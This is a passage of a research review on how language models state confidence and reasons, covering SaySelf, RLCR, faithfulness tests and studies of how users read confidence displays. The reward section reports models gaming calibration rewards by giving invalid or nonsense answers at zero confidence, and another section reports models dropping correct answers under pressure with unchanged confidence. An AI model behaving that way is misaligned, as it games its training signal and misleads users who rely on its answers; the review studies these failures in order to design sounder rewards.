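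Extracting a claim can also remove context that it needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a building architect named John Miller, and the claim would count as supported. In their tests, restoring the missing context changed the verdict for 11% to 14% of claims. Another 7% to 10% were supported with or without the context, but the evidence found for the version without context didn't support the full claim. A link to a source is therefore useful only if the reader checks that the source concerns the right person and event.

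Even relevant evidence can be wrong, and a claim that repeats a mistake in its source will pass. Conversely, the grading prompt that Bouchard and colleagues used counts any claim missing from the Wikipedia article as an error, even if it is true. Scores calibrated against those labels therefore match how often Wikipedia supports such claims, which can differ from how often they are true.

The graders also make mistakes. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of claims, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89% to 92% of them, but two models can make the same mistake. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found its LLM judge 94% accurate on long answers in a check of 50 samples.

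Small grading errors matter more when a system combines many claims. Suppose 95% of claims are true and the grader mislabels 6% of both true and false ones. It will mark 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 89.6% of claims as correct. Post-hoc calibration on those labels would lower an accurate confidence score of 0.95 to 0.896. For ten independent claims, the grading errors alone would then reduce the estimated chance that all are true from 0.60 to about 0.33.

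## Training a model to state its confidence and give reasons

The systems described so far leave the language model unchanged and compute a score from its output. A developer can also train the model to give an answer, a confidence score and a reason for the score in a single response. This avoids repeated sampling, and the reason can include a specific doubt for the user to check. But no published formula connects the reason to the score, so it is harder to tell whether the two are related.

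Without such training, even recent models can state confidence that has little to do with their accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three answers to their authors' ages. Three models did about as well as chance but reported a mean confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported only 67%. The test used just three texts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

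### SaySelf: reasons learned from disagreement

An early attempt to train both the number and the reason came from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*. They mainly used Mistral 7B, a small model that is now old, and built its training examples from its own disagreements:

1. The model answers each of 90,000 questions from HotpotQA 100 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A text encoder groups responses with similar meanings, and one response from each group is kept.
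3. A correct response becomes the training answer. Its group's share of the 100 samples, converted to a whole number from 1 to 10, becomes the training confidence. Questions with no correct response are dropped.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4 compares the groups and summarizes in one to three sentences what they disagree about.
5. The model learns to write the answer, the summary and the number, in that order.

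The prompt for GPT-4 includes an example about the husband of an actress in the film *Sky High*. The correct actress, Kelly Preston, appears in 6% of the samples, and Kristen Bell appears in 33%. The example summary expresses uncertainty about the actress and gives Bell a high probability. A training example built this way would give Preston's husband as the answer, a confidence of 1 out of 10, and a reason that favors Bell.

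GPT-4 had to write each summary in the first person, as if it were the model being trained, and never mention that there were several responses. The resulting text is one model's description of another model's samples, although it reads like introspection. After training, the model answers only once, so it has to predict what several samples would have shown.

Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the score was

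R = 1 − 2(y − q)²

This is the Brier score, rescaled so that higher is better. It gives no extra credit for being correct, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores as high as a correct answer with a confidence of 1.

### How SaySelf's numbers and reasons were judged

Xu and colleagues report that SaySelf had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, for example, it scored 0.356, against 0.667 when they asked the model directly for its confidence. But their printed formula averages the gap between confidence and outcome over single answers, whereas the usual ECE groups the answers by confidence first. If 70% of answers are right, a confidence of 0.7 for every answer gives 0.42 on this measure, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30. Overconfident scores can therefore get a better result than calibrated ones, so the published figures can't show that SaySelf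 is well calibrated.

The evidence on discrimination is better. SaySelf had the highest AUROC on every dataset, from 0.61 to 0.73. When the written reasons were removed from its training data, its AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Training on reasons apparently taught the model something useful about its errors, but this doesn't show that the reason written for a particular answer determines that answer's score.

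To judge faithfulness, the researchers sampled several responses to each question and had GPT-4 rate how well the model's reason captured the disagreement among them. SaySelf averaged 8.3 out of 10 on HotpotQA, compared with 5.1 to 6.7 for the other methods. Two doctoral students also rated 200 cases, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.89. GPT-4 had also written the training summaries, so it may have favored reasons in its own style.

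These ratings test whether the reason accurately describes the model's uncertainty, but not whether the reason or that uncertainty produced the confidence score. A model could describe its disagreements accurately and still base its score only on how familiar the topic is.

### RLCR: adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept a reward for correct answers and added a penalty equal to the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

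R = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. Ordinary training rewards only correctness, so it gives these answers 1 and 0 whatever their stated confidence and never penalizes a confident guess.

To see why the reward favors truthful probabilities, suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

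p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest expected reward for a given answer by stating the true probability that the answer is correct. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

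Some rewards favor honest confidence without favoring correct answers. The table compares two responses to a hard question. One is an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.3, and the other is deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| SaySelf's reward | 0.58 | 1 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | 0 |
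| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 |

Only RLCR's reward makes an honest attempt to answer worthwhile. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being correct. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model could give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, which resulted in zero accuracy and a perfect ECE of zero. Training a model on the Brier penalty alone had the same result on real questions.

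Such a collapse isn't inevitable. SaySelf kept most of its accuracy, and the logarithmic version of RLCR got 59.5% of HotpotQA questions right, only slightly fewer than the Brier version. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) also bases its reward on the logarithmic score.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model would encounter different degrees of uncertainty. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The separate classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are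 right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

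RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. However, its confidence scores still gave limited information about whether an individual answer was correct. Its Brier score was 0.21, only modestly better than the roughly 0.235 obtained by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had a large advantage over correctness-only training, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, which is too much to treat the scores as probabilities. The correctness-only model appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it almost always stated a confidence of 85% to 100%, and every method was right about 90% of the time on that dataset.

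The gain also depended on the model and the subject. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR only reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on math problems, but the classifier was better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

### What the written analysis added

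RLCR changes both the reward and the written analysis. To separate their effects, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and prompted the model rewarded only for correctness to write one.

| Model | Analysis written | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Average tokens, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
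| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The analysis helped in every comparison, but the reward mattered much more. An RLCR model without an analysis was far better calibrated than a correctness-only model with one. Removing the analysis put the RLCR model in a format it had not seen in training, which may account for some of the increase in ECE. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the analysis's content from the effect of writing more text before giving a number.

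Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty is even less certain to help. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six ways of getting a confidence score. Simply asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics and 0.77 in science and engineering, the best or nearly the best result in both. In mathematics, prompts that asked the model to explicitly consider its uncertainty did worse.

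Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis helps classifiers predict errors. They trained one set of classifiers on the RLCR model's responses, with the stated confidence deleted, and another on the correctness-only model's responses, which contain no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained with the analysis predicted errors better. At 7 billion, the two did about equally well, probably because a larger classifier can find the weak points in a solution without the help of the analysis.

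A model can also give a useful confidence score with an uninformative reason. In mathematics, the RLCR model's analyses were generic and often didn't mention particular steps of the solution, yet its ECE was 0.10. The researchers then tried giving the model 500 example analyses, written by DeepSeek-R1, before reinforcement learning. This made its analyses more specific, raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08. But accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped from 51% to 44%, mostly because the model had begun putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field.

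### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

A trained score could reflect whether an answer is right or only how settled the model is on it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They trained ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A probe at the end of the network produced the prediction, and the models wrote no reasons.

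Multiple-choice questions make it possible to compute both quantities exactly. The researchers defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They measured how concentrated the model's answers are by

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives them. UQLM's semantic entropy score has the same form but uses shares of sampled answers. With four options:

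| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The model's answers are equally consistent in the first and last rows, but in the last row it settles on a wrong answer. A confidence score for that row should be low if it tracks accuracy and high if it tracks consistency.

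The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems. The researchers split each dataset by topic, so that a model trained on, say, surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology. The correlation with accuracy was only 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the second figure measures the probe's predictions instead of the confidence the models wrote.

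On MedMCQA, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. The predictions formed a U when plotted against actual accuracy. They were high when the model was reliably right, lower when its answers varied, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

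On arithmetic the result was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. This is probably because the test topic, multiplication by a single digit, was close to the training topics, which included multiplication by larger numbers and addition and subtraction with single digits.

Yax and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. First, they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, and the predictions again tracked consistency. Second, they used a text encoder to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Arithmetic probably supplied most of the nearby questions, so the effect of distance is hard to fully separate from the effect of subject.

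The order of learning also suggests that the models learned how well they did on particular questions and very similar ones, rather than a general way to recognize errors. On the academic and medical datasets, their predictions tracked consistency early in training. Later, the predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the option probabilities are almost computed, so it may simply have read consistency from them. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle. Its predictions still tracked consistency, but less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.55. Their close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

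### What this means for confident errors

These results suggest that training a model to predict its accuracy won't generally enable it to detect confident errors in unfamiliar subjects. Yax and colleagues argue that a falsehood learned from the training text can produce the same internal signal as a fact, so the model may have no internal way to tell them apart. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly found that when a model makes an error because it recalls incorrect knowledge, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly.

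A trained confidence score may not be independent of the agreement between repeated answers. Outside the training domain, the two could be nearly the same signal, so averaging them into a composite score would add little. To detect confident errors, the developer would need outside evidence or graded answers from the domain where people will use the system.

The study tested small models that answered without reasoning first, so its findings may not apply to a large model that works through a problem and finds its own mistake. RLCR models reason before answering, but their results are at least compatible with the study's findings, since their ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on other questions.

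### Testing whether a reason produced the number

Suppose a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, writes that it may be confusing this date with 1859, when construction began, and states a confidence of 0.6. An experimenter can test whether the doubt produced the number by keeping the question and answer fixed, replacing the doubt with a statement that the date is well documented, and having the model state its confidence again. If the number stays at 0.6, the model did not need the written doubt to produce it. If the number rises to 0.9, the text influenced it.

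Deleting the reason is a weaker test because it also changes the length and format of the response. Paraphrasing the reason is a useful control, since a confidence score that depends on the doubt itself should stay the same when only the wording changes. A separate check is whether answers with a stated doubt are wrong more often, because a reason can influence the score and still be useless for finding errors.

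The clearest evidence for written reasoning comes from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to restate a problem, list the facts, plan, solve, and then assess the solution and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The reward included a Brier term. When the researchers artificially degraded correct reasoning, the models' confidence fell, so the ratings depended at least partly on the written text.

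This shows that confidence depended on the solution the model had written. But the experimenters altered the text before the self-assessment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the self-assessment itself, which is the part that explains the score to a user. The training also improved calibration. For the largest model, ECE on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for a model trained without the structured format or the confidence reward.

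The text of a model's reasoning can also influence its confidence score for poor reasons. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) suppressed certain phrases in models' reasoning and found that confidence changed, and that the length of the reasoning did not explain the change. If a phrase such as "wait" lowers the score wherever it appears, the score depends on the phrase but may not depend on the doubt it seems to express.

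In other experiments, confidence scores barely changed when they should have. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions about space and physics, then pressured them to change their answers, for example with three identical assertions that they were wrong. Some models abandoned correct answers, but no model's mean confidence moved by more than 0.079 under any condition. A user who saw only the final answer and its score could not tell that the model had just changed its answer.

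*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one before the model stated its confidence. The internal components that produce the stated confidence responded to the answer the model had committed to, but largely not to whether it was correct. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness.

### When the number takes shape

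If a model determines its confidence before writing the reason, the reason can't be the original source of the number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked for where information about the stated confidence appears inside the network. A linear readout of the network's state explained about 75% of the variation in confidence just after the answer, but only about 20% just before it. Altering the state at the earlier position had no effect on the stated number. The paper concludes that the model produces the answer first, then evaluates how well it fits the question in a separate step.

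That leaves two possibilities when a system writes a reason between its answer and its confidence score. Writing the reason may add to or change the model's evaluation of its answer, or the evaluation may shape both the reason and the score. In the second case, the reason could accurately report the model's doubt even though deleting it would not change the score. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model write several analyses of the same answer and found that the stated confidence usually varied little. Either explanation fits that result, because the analyses may all have raised the same doubts.

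Having a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response may make the rating less reliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal patterns that go with high confidence and with high accuracy. The patterns partly agreed when a model only rated its chance of success, but pointed in opposing directions when it also solved the problem in the same response. Written reasoning can also inflate token probabilities. According to *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model's reasoning makes its final answer easier to predict because the text already points to that answer, not because the answer is more likely to be right. A developer who combines token probabilities with written reasons should therefore check whether the probabilities still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

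### Disputes over what faithfulness tests measure

Some tests use the word "faithful" for a match between words and internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning by

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how certain the wording sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence. A step that sounds 0.9 certain when the estimate is 0.6 scores 0.7. This can reveal wording that is too assertive, but the result depends on how C is estimated. A high score also doesn't show that the internal confidence is calibrated or that the wording influenced the final number.

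*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of their own decisions. Asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain, so responses with and without a reason may come from different processes. This objection applies to the RLCR comparison with and without analysis. It applies less to replacing one reason with another, because the model writes or reads a reason in both conditions.

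Research on how models explain their answers, rather than their confidence scores, gives some grounds for optimism. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped both people and LLM judges predict how the models would answer related questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would change their decision, and larger models more often named changes that actually did. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, their explanations became more like people's and less faithful. If the same is true of reasons for confidence, developers who select the reasons that sound most sensible to human reviewers could end up with ones that reveal less about the score.

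## How people read confidence scores and explanations

Even a well-calibrated score with an accurate explanation is useful only if it leads people to better decisions. Experiments with human readers measure three outcomes: trust, which people report themselves, usually as a rating; reliance, which is behavior such as following the system's answers or skipping their own checks; and the accuracy of their final decisions.

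*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a language model's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported trusting the model significantly less than they did with the baseline interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

Reliance can also change without affecting accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. People adopt a share F of its correct answers and replace a share R of its wrong answers with the right one, which researchers call error recovery. Then

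accuracy of decisions = a × F + (1 − a) × R

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and people accept 75% of its correct outputs and correct 37.5% of its wrong ones. Their final answers are then right 60% of the time. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 85% of the correct outputs but correct only 22.5% of the wrong ones, their final answers are still right 60% of the time, although they now follow the system more often.

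Many of these studies aim for "trust calibration". *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) defines this as people adjusting their trust to match a system's actual reliability. A calibrated score doesn't guarantee calibrated trust, because people may misread or ignore the score.

### What "85% confident" means to users

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs such as a confidence of 85% below an answer about a drug's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted the percentage in different ways:

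- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how far the answer rests on the source it cites
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. How someone interprets a score may affect whether they check the answer. Someone who reads 85% as a probability may check an important answer, while someone who thinks the chatbot has already verified it may not. One participant said she wouldn't need to check an answer herself if the confidence was high.

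Explaining what the number measures could remove this ambiguity. Participants often asked for such an explanation, and Warren and colleagues recommend providing one, but their study did not test whether it leads people to interpret the number as intended. The study's eight young participants are also too few to show how common each interpretation is.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly. The most common way of checking an answer was to look for more information online, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common. Still, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence in health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

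Confidence expressed in words is ambiguous too. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed native speakers of seven languages phrases expressing different levels of certainty and asked how likely a model seemed to think its answer was correct. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values. Each language had its own phrases and at most ten raters, so some of the differences may come from the phrases.

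### How indicators affect first impressions

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and came with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a text label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
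- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers set the confidence levels themselves, so either a right or a wrong answer could appear with high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated answers shown with high confidence as more accurate than those shown with low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62). In the same group, correct answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary confidence level therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, although both effects were small.

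Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Trust was significantly higher with text labels and with source icons, by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. No other differences in trust between displays were significant, so the experiment doesn't show that any indicator raised trust compared with a plain answer. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, since many of the answers were wrong.

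Next, the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct. The type of display then no longer had a significant effect on trust, probably because an indicator only helps people guess whether an answer is right, and they no longer had to guess. Participants trusted correct answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones. Indicators may still be useful in practice, because users often have to act before they learn whether an answer was correct.

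Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell after this disclosure by 0.57 points when the stated confidence was high and by 0.41 when it was low. Part of this difference may be because high confidence had raised trust in the first place. Warren and colleagues suggest that systems should lean towards stating low confidence, because people react badly to confident errors. But scores that are deliberately too low are also miscalibrated and would lead people to check more correct answers.

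Even a well-calibrated system makes some confident errors, and users may not forgive them. One interviewee said that a wrong answer given with high confidence would probably make him stop using AI.

The paper also suggests that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions. People trusted medical answers less, but the interaction between topic and confidence level was not significant. The experiment measured only opinions of a screenshot, so it provides no evidence about reliance or decisions.

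### Confidence scores and similar past cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly by asking 272 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups received predictions from a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model that was right in 80% of the cases. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw either the model's overall accuracy, its confidence score for the case, or its accuracy on similar people.

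For the last display, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the random forest makes mistakes. The tree sorts people into groups with similar characteristics. For each person, the participant sees the share of that person's group that the random forest classified correctly, such as 82.5%, next to the forest's overall accuracy of 80%. This share is easy to explain because it is an observed success rate, but its relevance depends on how similar the people in the group are.

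The last three columns of the table are odds ratios calculated from the published regressions. They compare the odds of following the AI with those in the prediction-only group.

| Display | Decisions correct | Following correct predictions | Following errors with high scores | Following errors with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
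| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People shown similar cases made better decisions than those shown overall accuracy, but only by 1.9 percentage points, and the paper reports no direct test of this difference. The group shown a plain confidence score had the highest average, but its lead over the similar-cases group was also small.

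Both case-specific numbers helped people reject wrong predictions that had low scores, but also made them more likely to follow wrong predictions that had high scores. These effects roughly canceled out, so most of the gain came from people following more correct predictions.

In the original study, people who saw the similar-case figure followed the AI's confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed them less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which applies the study's results to medicine, describes similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results don't support this if the comparison is with seeing only the prediction.

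The scores came from a real model, but Behzad and colleagues selected the cases, and half of the model's errors had misleadingly high scores. The two case-specific numbers were always on the same side of 80%, so the study can't show which one people should follow when the two disagree. Participants also learned after every decision whether they were right, which gave them practice that few users get.

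### Explanations compared with probabilities

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with displayed probabilities. They gave 100 students visual puzzles with one panel missing from a three-by-three grid, and gave another 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group of 20 students saw a different display, except for one puzzle group that had no AI. In every group that used the AI, it was right on six of the ten items.

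| Task and display | Correct AI answers followed | AI errors recovered | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

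On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who saw explanations, but recovery did not differ significantly across the four AI conditions (p = .055).

The paper's first version reported a significant difference and concluded that explanations made people worse at catching errors in visual reasoning. However, it reported essentially the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The August 2026 revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describes the gap without claiming it is statistically significant, and concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. It still reports identical statistics for recovery and accuracy on the LSAT questions, so it is also unclear whether the LSAT recovery result is significant.

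Another weakness of the puzzle comparison is that the gap could reflect the models or the puzzles instead of the display. The explanations accompanied predictions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The puzzles also differed, because the researchers had to find six correct and four incorrect predictions for each condition.

Both sets of probabilities came from real models, but Cohen and colleagues did not calibrate them. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often stated very high confidence in wrong answers, so students could learn little from the probabilities about which answers to doubt. The poor result for probabilities on those questions is therefore only weak evidence against showing a well-calibrated score.

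Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if DCNet's answer had replaced the student's whenever DCNet's top two probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding for themselves. This suggests that even the uncalibrated probabilities contained information that the students did not fully use. The calculation reused the students' answers, so a new experiment would have to confirm the gain.

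### When explanations persuade and when they help

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose significantly after the explanation.

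An explanation's length alone can have this effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation, without a confidence score, and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, measured from token probabilities. The three models tested are all old now.

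Longer explanations raised people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an experiment they might look up the answer, so knowing when to check could still help.

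In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high school graduates who mostly could not check the answers themselves. Participants judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of those answers were wrong. The shares of wrong answers that participants accepted are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

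| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Only the display of arguments for and against clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones. However, each acceptance figure is based on fewer than 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

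Palod and colleagues describe the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. The figures only partly support this, because showing people either one raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. The researchers also say that both increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

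How much an explanation helped also depended on what the reader already knew. The model's reasoning and its summary seemed to help most when participants were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against helped most when they doubted they could solve it. This fits the idea that explanations help when readers can check them.

The LSAT result may have a similar cause. Students can check an argument about a logic question against the question's text more easily than they can check a verbal description of a visual pattern against the puzzle. ChatGPT-5 was also prompted to discuss every answer option, which may have helped students notice a better one. Since the two tasks used different models and questions, the study can't confirm either cause.

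### Has anyone tested a composite score with its breakdown?

None of these experiments showed people a composite score with the contribution of each signal. The written explanations in the studies by Cohen, Steyvers and Palod gave reasons for or against an answer. They did not explain how a system had calculated a confidence score, so their effects may not carry over to a message such as "nine of ten repeated answers agreed".

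The closest test is by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed everyone the same answers by GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

- a single uncertainty score that the model stated for the whole answer
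- a diagram with an overall score for the main claim and a separate score for each argument supporting or attacking it
- the answer with each word shaded according to its token probability

The diagram resembles a composite score with a breakdown, although its parts are arguments instead of signals such as consistency and token probability. People who saw the diagram checked outside sources less but did not agree with the AI more often. Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

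The drop in checking is a concern because the scores came from a real model and the researchers did not select answers for the quality of their scores. A detailed breakdown may make readers think someone has already examined the answer, much as one of Warren's interviewees took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had verified the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method and visual design for each display, so the effect may come from the diagram's format rather than the extra detail.

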